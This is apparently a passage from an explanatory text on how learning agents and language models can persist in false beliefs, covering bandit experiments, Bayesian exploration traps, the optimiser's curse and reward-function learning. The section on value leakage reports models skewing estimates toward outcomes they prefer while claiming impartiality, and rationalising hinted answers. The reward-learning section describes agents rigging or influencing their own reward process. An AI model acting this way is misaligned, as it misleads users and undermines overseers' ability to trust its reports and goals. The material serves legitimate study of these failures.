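A simpler experiment shows that models can repeat a choice even when it usually fails. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets in search of gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition. When both planets had gold only 25% of the time, the models nearly always started with planet X. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games and switched after only 3% to 9% of failures.

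The models still found gold about 25 times per game, as they would have with any other pattern of choices, but they could not have learned that their choices made no difference without trying both planets properly. This behaviour differs from the hot stove effect because the models stayed with an option that failed three times out of four. An agent can be badly informed about its alternatives because it avoids them after poor results or because it rarely switches.

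When planet X had gold 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the language models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds at the same setting. This may overstate their ability, because they already tended to start with X, and Wang and colleagues did not report results with Y as the better planet. They also fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that the language models updated their estimates slowly and then nearly always chose the option with the higher estimate. But the learning model had no separate term for habit, so it could not distinguish a strong preference from a tendency to repeat the last choice.

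The objection is right that stratified choices alone do not prove false beliefs, but they can still do harm. If a model never hires Wekis as doctors, Weki applicants lose those jobs whatever the model believes about them. Someone who later looks at the records may also conclude that Wekis are unsuited to medicine. (A later section covers what happens when an agent's choices affect the data from which it or others learn.)

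### Names and expectations

Whether a result seems poor depends on what the agent expected. A language model's expectations can come from the wording of the task. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points on average. In one condition the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". In others the names suggested which option was best, either correctly or in reverse, so that the option that paid least might be called "Highest".

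The researchers measured regret, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. These are the results when payoffs did not vary and the prompt described the task as a bandit problem:

| Model | Random names | Correct rank names | Reversed rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

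With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours less-tried options and has a regret of 0.15 on this task. With reversed names, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the worst option. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo chose the worst option every time, giving it a regret of 1.00. Payoffs did not vary, so trying each option once would have been enough to find the best. These are small models, and each result comes from only ten runs, but the differences are large.

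A payoff of 25 points may have seemed good enough to a model that had not seen the alternatives. When Austin and colleagues changed the payoffs to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more and relied less on the names. The differences between the options did not change, so a learner that looked only at those differences would have had no reason to explore more. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from their training data what rewards normally look like, and that negative numbers prompted them to try something else.

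## Can an ideal Bayesian agent stay wrong for ever?

An ideal Bayesian agent gives the truth some prior probability, updates its beliefs without error and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. It can still hold a false belief for ever, even though it does not use the simple averages that can produce the hot stove effect, because its actions determine what evidence it gets.

### Watching and acting

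A Bayesian agent that only observes does much better. Suppose it gives prior probability w to the true account of how its observations arise. It then gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability the sequence has under the true account. On the penalty scale from the discussion of meta-induction, its total penalty is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of someone who knew the truth. If w is one in a million, the difference is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence, so in the long run the agent must predict almost as well as someone who knew the truth.

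Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth". In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note that its predictions converge even if the observations are not independent and the future differs from the past. The no-free-lunch theorems do not contradict this, because a prior that weights all endless sequences equally gives each of them a probability of zero.

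The result also applies to an agent that acts, but only to the observations its actions produce. The value of a policy is the reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The agent may never learn the value of actions it does not take.

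### Giving up on a good option

Consider a bandit problem with two options. Option A pays one point with a known probability of 0.5. Option B is either good, paying a point with probability 0.7, or bad, paying one with probability 0.2. The agent knows that 70% of such options are good, so its expected payoff from B is:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55

A short-sighted agent, which considers only the next payoff, therefore tries B. If B pays nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

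P(B is good | one failure) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.467

The expected payoff from B falls to 0.433, and the agent switches to A. Results from A give it no information about B, so it never returns to B. A good option fails on its first trial 30% of the time, and the agent then abandons it. The agent may also give up later, for example after one success and two failures. Altogether, it abandons a good option in about 39% of cases.

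The agent has reasoned correctly. Out of 100 such agents, about 45 will see B fail on the first trial, and 21 of these will have a good B, which matches their 47% belief that B is good. But those 21 agents will lose an average of 0.2 points per round for ever, and they will not be able to detect this from what they observe.

A far-sighted agent has a reason to try B again, because finding out that B is good would improve all its later payoffs. But the economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even an agent that experiments optimally can stop too early. In his example, a shop that does not know how well its product sells at each of two prices may settle permanently on the worse price.

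We can see why in the bandit example. Suppose each payoff counts γ times as much as one a round earlier. If B is good, trying it again gains at most 0.2 points per round for ever, which is worth 0.2/(1 − γ). If B is bad, trying it again costs at least 0.3 points. Let p be the probability that B is good. The agent will certainly stop trying B when:

p × 0.2/(1 − γ) < (1 − p) × 0.3

Each failure multiplies the odds that B is good by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so a long enough run of failures always makes the agent stop.

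| γ | Failures at the start that always end exploration | Chance of this if B is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (short-sighted) | 1 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.07% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.007% |

These are the minimum chances that the agent abandons a good option, because it may also stop after fewer failures or give up later. A more patient agent makes this mistake less often but can still make it.

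### Self-confirming equilibrium

An agent can also stay wrong without ever getting a bad result. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes, but they can still be false about actions that nobody takes. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, contrast this with a Nash equilibrium, in which beliefs must be correct about those actions too.

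*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) describes a central bank that can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. With a floating currency, the bank gets one point if the economy booms. With a peg, it gets 1.5 points for a boom but loses one point if speculators attack the currency. In a simplified version, the bank knows that the chance of a boom is 50% with a floating currency and 83.3% with a peg, and that speculators never attack a floating currency. The chance that they attack a pegged currency is 10%, but the bank thinks it is probably 90%.

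| Policy | Expected payoff if attacks have a 10% chance (true) | Expected payoff if attacks have a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Float | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Peg | 1.15 | 0.35 |

A short-sighted bank will float if it gives the 90% figure a probability above 81%. It then sees no attacks, as it expected, and learns nothing about what would happen under a peg. All its forecasts about the floating currency are correct, yet it gives up more than half of the payoff it could have. In the original example, the bank is also unsure how likely booms are. Fudenberg and colleagues find that this bank may never try a peg, however patient it is, if it starts out sure enough that speculators would attack.

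### Dogmatic priors

The central bank considers only a few possibilities, but a much broader prior does not solve the problem. AIXI is a theoretical Bayesian agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of intelligence. Its prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program can describe, and the standard version gives more to those with shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but if its environment is computable, its prior gives the true environment some probability.

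Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI can nevertheless follow almost any policy if it has an unfortunate prior. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure a policy's value on the same scale. The proof constructs the prior as follows:

1. Choose a computable policy, such as "take only city jobs", and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define an environment that matches the predictions of an ordinary universal prior as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, every later reward is zero.
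3. Combine this environment with the ordinary prior, giving the environment 1/ε = 100 times as much weight.

While the agent takes only city jobs, the two parts of the prior make the same predictions, so the evidence never changes their relative weights, which stay at about 99% and 1%. If the agent took a rural job, it would expect a value of at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, because only the ordinary part allows any reward after that. So it will keep to city jobs as long as it expects them to have a value above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior".

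The agent's policy can be poor. In a task that gives one point for each correctly predicted binary digit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, compared with half for tossing a coin.

A dogmatic prior would do little harm to a passive forecaster. It amounts to measuring simplicity in a different programming language, one in which the programs for ordinary environments are only seven bits longer when ε is 0.01. For a forecaster, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its actions can prevent it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct its prior.

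AIXI still learns the value of its own policy. The agent that takes only city jobs will come to predict accurately how well they pay, and its false belief is about the rural jobs it never takes.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages in their proofs are unnatural, but say that there is no accepted definition of a natural one. A related result by Laurent Orseau does not need a specially chosen prior. Leike calls this result the "good enough effect", in which a Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments may eventually decide that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile. In the proof, one action reliably gives a reward of 0.5, while exploring means going without reward for a long time. The agent eventually stops exploring. If the environment then changes so that exploring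 would lead to more reward, the agent never finds out, and the value of its policy stays 0.5 below the best possible.

### When every hypothesis is false

So far, the truth has had some prior probability. If it has none, the agent's model is misspecified. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 what then happens to a passive Bayesian. Let p(y) be the true probability of an observation y, and q(y) its probability under some hypothesis. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the hypothesis fits:

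divergence = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is the average extra penalty, in bits per observation, for using the hypothesis instead of the truth. Berk proved that a Bayesian's beliefs come to concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a coin is fair, but the observer thinks the chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The best fit is 0.6, with a divergence of 0.03 bits per toss, and the next best is 0.3, with 0.13 bits. After 100 tosses, the evidence typically favours 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to 1, so the observer becomes almost certain of 0.6, which is false. If the only hypotheses are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally well, and the observer's beliefs swing for ever between near-certainty in one and in the other.

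For an agent that acts, the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo therefore introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016. It has two conditions:

- Every action that the agent takes is optimal given its beliefs.
- The agent believes only in hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce.

Suppose that a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the lower price earns more on average, 68 rather than 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal α − β × price, but considers only values of α from 33 to 40 and of β from 3 to 3.5. The true values, α = 42 and β = 4, lie outside these ranges.

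If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. It then expects to sell 10 units at the higher price, for a revenue of 100, so it switches. If it always charges 10, several pairs of values fit perfectly, but all of them predict a revenue of 54 to 60 at the lower price, so it switches back. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixture of the two prices. Let s be the proportion of the time that it charges 10. When s is small, the best fit is:

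α = 40, β = (3 + 92s)/(1 + 24s)

The monopolist is willing to use both prices only if it expects the same revenue from each:

2(40 − 2β) = 10(40 − 10β), so β = 10/3 and s = 1/36

In the long run, the agent charges the higher price about once every 36 periods and never settles on either price. It expects a revenue of 66.7 at both prices, and its actual average is also (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7, so its total revenue doesn't reveal that anything is wrong. At the higher price, it expects to sell 6.7 units and sells only 2, which does reveal an error, but it has no hypothesis that would explain the difference better.

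### Where misspecified agents end up

Fudenberg and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the prior, an agent with a finite set of actions can settle only on an action that is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, however patient it is. The action must also remain optimal under whichever of the best-fitting hypotheses the agent comes to favour. This is because, as in the second coin example, when hypotheses fit equally well, the agent's beliefs eventually swing towards each of them, and the agent will switch if one of them makes another action look better.

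Agents that do settle may choose badly. In another of their examples, a seller produces one or two units, and a rival sees this and responds. The rival tends to produce less when the seller produces more, but the seller believes that its own output doesn't affect the rival's.

| Seller's output | Rival's average output | Seller's average profit | Profit the seller would expect from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
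| 1 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.17 |

Producing two units is better, but a seller that produces one will see no reason to switch. The seller has some chance of settling permanently on either output, whatever probabilities it initially gives to its hypotheses. Whether it settles on the better output can therefore depend on early luck.

A very small error in the model can have a large effect. Esponda and Pouzo discuss work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii on someone who judges their own ability from successes and failures, but slightly underestimates how often people succeed regardless of ability. As this person grows more certain, they put less effort into testing themselves. The results then provide little information about ability, so even a slight excess of successes looks like evidence of talent. Eventually, the person becomes convinced that they have the highest ability they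 had considered possible, whatever their true ability.

An agent's actions do not always settle, as the monopolist example shows. For such cases, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) prove a more general result in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*. They define a set of actions that are optimal under beliefs formed from the best-fitting hypotheses, and show that any action an agent keeps returning to must belong to this set. According to their 2026 review, researchers are now starting to study agents who know that their models may be wrong, and which false models are likely to persist.

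### Thompson sampling

When the truth is among an agent's hypotheses, one remedy is to keep exploring, as Thompson sampling does. In the bandit example, a Thompson sampling agent that has seen B fail once thinks B is 47% likely to be the better option, so it would still try B 47% of the time. After six failures in a row, when the far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99 would have given up, the Thompson sampling agent would still try B about once every 155 rounds. Because it never stops exploring, it will eventually recognise a good option.

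In more complicated environments, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In Leike's version, the agent follows each hypothesis for as long as future rewards matter much to it, because some rewards come only after many steps of exploration. Leike proves that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment that the prior gives positive probability.

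The guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes. The agent may also keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they become rarer. Early exploration can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose one option gives 0.99 points, one of 100 others gives 1 point, and the rest give none. Always choosing the first option would lose one point over 100 rounds compared with always choosing the best. Thompson sampling would try about half of the other options before finding the best one, and so lose about 50 points.

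### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Exploration is more dangerous when a single mistake can be permanent. Suppose a delivery agent earns one point per job on its usual route. A new route over an old bridge would earn 1.2 points per job if the bridge is sound. If it isn't, the bridge will collapse on the first crossing and the agent will never earn anything again. A far-sighted Bayesian agent would cross only if it thought the bridge was more than about 83% likely to be sound, because 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

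Now suppose the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the bridge is sound. The Bayesian agent stays away. With Thompson sampling, the agent has a 1% chance of crossing each time it draws a hypothesis, and that chance stays the same because the agent learns nothing about the bridge on its usual route. The repeated sampling that kept it from abandoning a good option will therefore make it cross sooner or later, even though it is 99% sure that the bridge will collapse and destroy it.

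Leike's guarantee does not prevent this. After the collapse, every action is equally worthless, so the agent counts as optimal whatever it does. He also points out that an agent must explore every possible trap to be sure of becoming optimal in every environment, since any trap might contain something valuable. Leike and Hutter raise the same concern about another exploring agent, BayesExp, which must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

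No learning rule can avoid the problem entirely. In an example that Leike takes from Hutter, an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to the highest reward for ever and the other to none, and nothing indicates which is which. Any policy that does well in this environment does badly in the version with the two actions swapped.

Stronger guarantees therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike proves that if it can, and if it discounts future rewards suitably, its average loss of reward per step under Thompson sampling shrinks to zero.

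An agent that stays off the bridge will have the same experience whether the bridge is sound or not. It can find out safely only from evidence that does not require it to cross, such as an engineer's inspection. (A later section covers how agents can find and handle gaps in their experience.)

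## How do an agent's own goals shape its conclusions?

An agent's goals can affect its conclusions in both sensible and mistaken ways. If an agent stays off a bridge because crossing looks too dangerous, its goals limit what it will learn. Less obviously, goals can influence which cases it checks, which of its estimates it acts on and sometimes which answer it would prefer. An agent may also treat its own preferences as evidence about everyone else's.

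### Looking where success is expected

Suppose the delivery agent suspects that jobs in the old town run late. It could check jobs in the old town, where it expects delays, or jobs elsewhere, where it doesn't. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls the first option positive testing, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts that the property will be present. A negative test checks a case where it predicts that the property will be absent.

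People mostly use positive tests. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, and got a "yes" every time. The rule was "any increasing numbers", so no triple that went up by two could have exposed their mistake. A negative test such as 2, 4, 7 would have exposed it.

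Psychologists often described positive testing, or checking the cases a hypothesis picks out, as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha argue that it is usually a good strategy, because many of the things we try to predict are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 addresses cause late deliveries, and an agent's hypothesis picks out 100 addresses, only 60 of them correctly. Checking one of those 100 addresses has a 40% chance of finding an error. The other 900 include the 40 problem addresses that the hypothesis misses, so checking an address there has only a 4.4% chance.

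More generally, let p be the proportion of cases that have the property. If the hypothesis covers the right number of cases, it wrongly includes as many as it wrongly leaves out. A positive test is then (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to find an error, so positive tests are more likely to find one whenever p is below one half. This reasoning fails in Wason's task because the typical first guess covers far too few triples.

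An agent that does only positive testing can't discover that its hypothesis is too narrow, although positive testing is therefore not an error in itself. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to sell its products, when any visual advertising would work. If it buys only television commercials, they will keep succeeding and it will never find out that other visual advertising works too. Its goal of selling products makes it more likely to buy only television commercials, because a negative test means paying for an advertisement that it expects to fail.

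Language models have similar trouble. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave 12 models a word-based version of Wason's task, in which a model might see three vertebrates and have to work out that the rule was "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Models without extended reasoning found it in 33% to 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive.

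This correlation could arise because stronger models are better at everything. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it changed the instructions and kept the models the same. It used two prompts adapted from research on people, one of which asked for a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. Among six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among five that did not, one prompt raised the average a little and the other lowered it. Both studies mainly used rules broader than the obvious first guess, so they tested whether models can abandon positive testing when it stops working, not whether it is a bad strategy overall.

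### Choosing goals that are already easy

Agents that set their own goals decide what they will practise. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes players could infer from the others.

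People got 40% of their recipes right while learning and 64% right when tested on the original six. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while learning, but their scores fell sharply on the test. They had mostly chosen easy potions and repeated recipes they already knew. A player who correctly makes the same potion every turn has a perfect record while learning, but would get only one in six right on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more and had a nearly perfect score on the original six, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout.

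Nobody had told the players about the test or rewarded them for learning, so repeating a known recipe was not a mistake under the rules of the game. But a player's success rate should not be taken as a measure of how well the player knew the six potions. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning somewhat reduced its drop in performance.

### The optimiser's curse

An agent usually chooses the option that looks best. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good.

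For example, suppose the delivery agent compares ten routes that are in fact equally quick, and its estimate of the time each one saves has a standard error of one minute. The winning route will look better than it is by 1.54 minutes on average, which is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Smith and Winkler's own example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options and an average error of 0.85. The error grows with the number of options:

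| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The average overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to some of their figures, because luck then has less influence on which option is chosen. With two options whose true values are two standard errors apart, it is 0.21 standard errors, compared with 0.56 when the true values are equal.

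Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose the true values of routes follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the estimates have standard error s. The corrected estimate is:

m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

If τ and s are both one minute, this correction halves each estimate's distance from the mean. On average, the best of ten estimates will be 2.18 minutes above the mean and the true value of that route will be 1.09 minutes above it, so the correction removes the average error exactly.

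The correction changes what the agent should expect, but it can change which route the agent should choose only when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose m is zero and τ is one minute. A route that seems to save three minutes, with a standard error of two minutes, has a corrected estimate of 0.6 minutes. A route that seems to save two minutes, with a standard error of half a minute, has a corrected estimate of 1.6 minutes, so it is the better choice.

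The agent needs a reasonable prior for this, but it can often estimate one from the options themselves. If its estimates have a variance of 2 and measurement error accounts for 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which is based on this idea. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post with the same title as their paper, mentions a similar paper that the statistician co-wrote a year after theirs, using the same approach.

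Choosing the option that looks best is therefore reasonable, but trusting its estimate without adjustment is an error. Unlike the hot stove effect, this error soon corrects itself if the agent keeps using the route it chose. In a one-off choice, such as buying a vehicle, the agent cannot correct the estimate this way before it has paid.

### Treating oneself as typical

People tend to think a choice is more common if they made it themselves than if they made the opposite one. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect and long treated it as a bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes disagreed, pointing out that we can learn something about how common a choice is from a single observation, even when that observation is of ourselves (Dawes, 1999).

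To see how much we can learn, let p be the proportion of people who would choose A over B, and suppose that all values of p are equally likely beforehand. Someone who chooses A should then give each value of p a probability density of 2p, which has a mean of:

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

Suppose two people choose between A and B, and each starts by treating every possible split of other people's choices as equally likely. If each then counts their own choice as one observation, the person who chooses A should estimate that two thirds of others would also choose A, while the person who chooses B should estimate that only one third would choose A. Their estimates are 33 percentage points apart, so at least one must be wrong, but neither person has made an error in reasoning.

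The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research by the psychologist Brian Mullen on game-show contestants who guessed how many of the studio audience knew an answer. Contestants who knew it themselves guessed too high, even though accurate guesses earned them more money, and they overestimated most when few people knew it. This pattern partly follows from Dawes's argument. If only 10% of people know an answer, someone who knows it and estimates 67% will be 57 points too high, but if 60% know it, the same estimate will be only 7 points too high. The contestants' real mistake may be to overlook that people who get onto quiz shows know more than the average audience member.

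Dawes's defence assumes that we have no other information and are as good as a random draw from the population. A stricter test is whether people give their own choice more weight than a randomly chosen stranger's. In 1994, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reported three experiments suggesting that they do. Participants' estimates depended more on their own response to a statement than on another person's. They still favoured their own response after learning that 20 randomly chosen people had all answered the same way. With a uniform prior, 20 answers of A should lead someone who also chose A to estimate A's share at 22/23 (96%), and someone who chose B to estimate it at 21/23 (91%), a difference of only about four points.

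The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel found in 2000 that this extra weight disappeared when participants saw representative information about others and earned money for accuracy. People can apparently treat themselves as one case among many, at least when they can see the other cases.

### When an agent has a stake in the answer

Preferring an answer is usually not evidence that it is true, so letting the preference affect the conclusion is an error, unlike positive testing or learning from one's own case. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this error. They define value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer when the user would not want them to.

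In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet with a friend, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swaps the two causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when there is no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that favours the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58% of the time.

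In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate at most 40 million giraffe spots to produce the good donation. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate starts at 54 million and falls through 52.6, 48 and 41 million to 36 million, and the model repeatedly describes its answer as honest. Each revision changed a plausible assumption, such as the number of spots per giraffe. But an agent that keeps revising until it gets an answer it likes will favour that answer, even if each revision is reasonable. Betley and colleagues found that models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold.

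The models differed in how openly they let the bet influence their answers. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stated in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good donation. To find out how often models hid the influence, the researchers calculated how many answers must have been biased to produce the overall shift, then attributed as many of these as possible to runs in which the model admitted or at least mentioned the influence. For Claude models, a large share of the biased answers still had to come from runs in which the model claimed to be ignoring the bet.

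Wanting to please the user could explain part of the result, since the user presumably prefers the good cause. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Other tests are harder to explain this way:

- A user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer, and asks only for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, which tends to support leaving, in 50% of answers when the offer came from its developer, Anthropic. When Anthropic was the current employer, it did so in 15%.
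- Friends ask a model to choose between two leisure activities at random. GPT-5.5's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with its stated preferences. Access to a clock that it could use as a source of random digits lowered this only to 0.53, because it often decided what the digits would mean after seeing them. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.
- A coding agent picks the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models at random. Claude Code and Codex both favoured answers with the names of more capable models, and to some extent those from their own developers. The bias disappeared when the instructions told them to load only the questions and answers.

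In the job example, the user gets a skewed sample of the research even if every summary is accurate. A simple precaution, suggested by the last example, is to keep information about the stake from whoever is judging.

These tests cannot rank models by honesty. Betley and colleagues developed most of them on Claude models, and a model might show no bias only because it has no preference about the outcome. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI in the job test, for example, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

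Other influences can also bias a model's reasoning towards an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, put hints in multiple-choice questions and found that models sometimes chose the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A classifier given a model's internal activity from before the model began to reason could predict this as well as another language model that read the finished reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that when training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with a model's written principles, the model increasingly made excuses for that behaviour in its reasoning.

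However, models do not share every human motive. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political reasoning studies on ten models. Without an assigned persona, the models did not show the pattern found in people.

### Learning what to value

Some AI agents learn their goals from people while they are already acting. (A later section covers goals that models learn wrongly in training.) Such an agent might be able to influence what it learns, and so end up with a goal that is easier to achieve. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a condition that rules out one form of this. Let R be a possible reward function, which is a rule that says how much reward each outcome deserves, and let h be the agent's history. The learning process is unbiased if, for every R:

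E[P(R | h)] is the same for every policy

The agent's choice of policy must not change the probability it expects to assign to R in the end. A Bayesian agent learning about a fixed fact meets this condition automatically, since it can't expect any test to move its belief in a particular direction.

Armstrong's example shows what can go wrong otherwise. An agent acts once, choosing a₀ or a₁. It will conclude that the correct reward function is R₀ if it chooses a₀, and R₁ if it chooses a₁.

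| | Reward for a₀ | Reward for a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| According to R₀ | 2 | 3 |
| According to R₁ | 0 | 1 |

The agent will receive 2 if it chooses a₀, because R₀ will then apply, but only 1 if it chooses a₁. An agent that maximises the reward it expects to receive will therefore choose a₀, even though both reward functions rate a₁ higher.

A commenter on the same post gives a more concrete version, in which an agent can offer someone heroin or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 points without asking and 7 with asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 without asking and 1 with asking. Asking is worth more under either conclusion, but the agent gets 5 points by not asking and 1 by asking.

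The commenter suggests that the agent should judge actions by its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only afterwards. This would work in the table if R₀ and R₁ were equally likely at the start, because a₁ would have an average reward of 2 and a₀ of 1. Armstrong replies that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has done before, so the problem can return when the agent acts more than once.

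Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a process that meets the condition "unriggable". They simulated an agent that could ask a parent whether it should become a banker, for 10 points, or a doctor, for 1 point. It lost 0.1 points with each step. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking. Until it asked, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so it expected to score ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points by becoming a banker without asking. Asking first would have earned it at most 0.7. Judged by the answer its parents would have given, it scored −0.1.

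An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets the point if its side loses. The chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will reverse the reward.

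Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, "uninfluenceability", under which the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. One way to achieve this is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" could write whatever it liked in the envelope. If the instruction refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about the answer from its own message. In the career simulation, an agent whose reward was defined by what its mother would say if asked went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

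Such definitions require designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" or a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

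## What happens when an agent's conclusions change its future data?

An agent can influence the data it learns from even when it has no stake in the answer. Its conclusions guide its actions, which affect what it observes and learns from next. In some of these feedback loops only the records change, as when police look for crime in one district and not in another. In others the world changes too, and a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts.

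### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record the crimes they come across on patrol, and the software uses these records for its next predictions, so where it sends officers affects the data it uses later. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with a Pólya urn, a container of coloured balls whose contents change after each draw.

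Suppose a town has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The software draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district.
2. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

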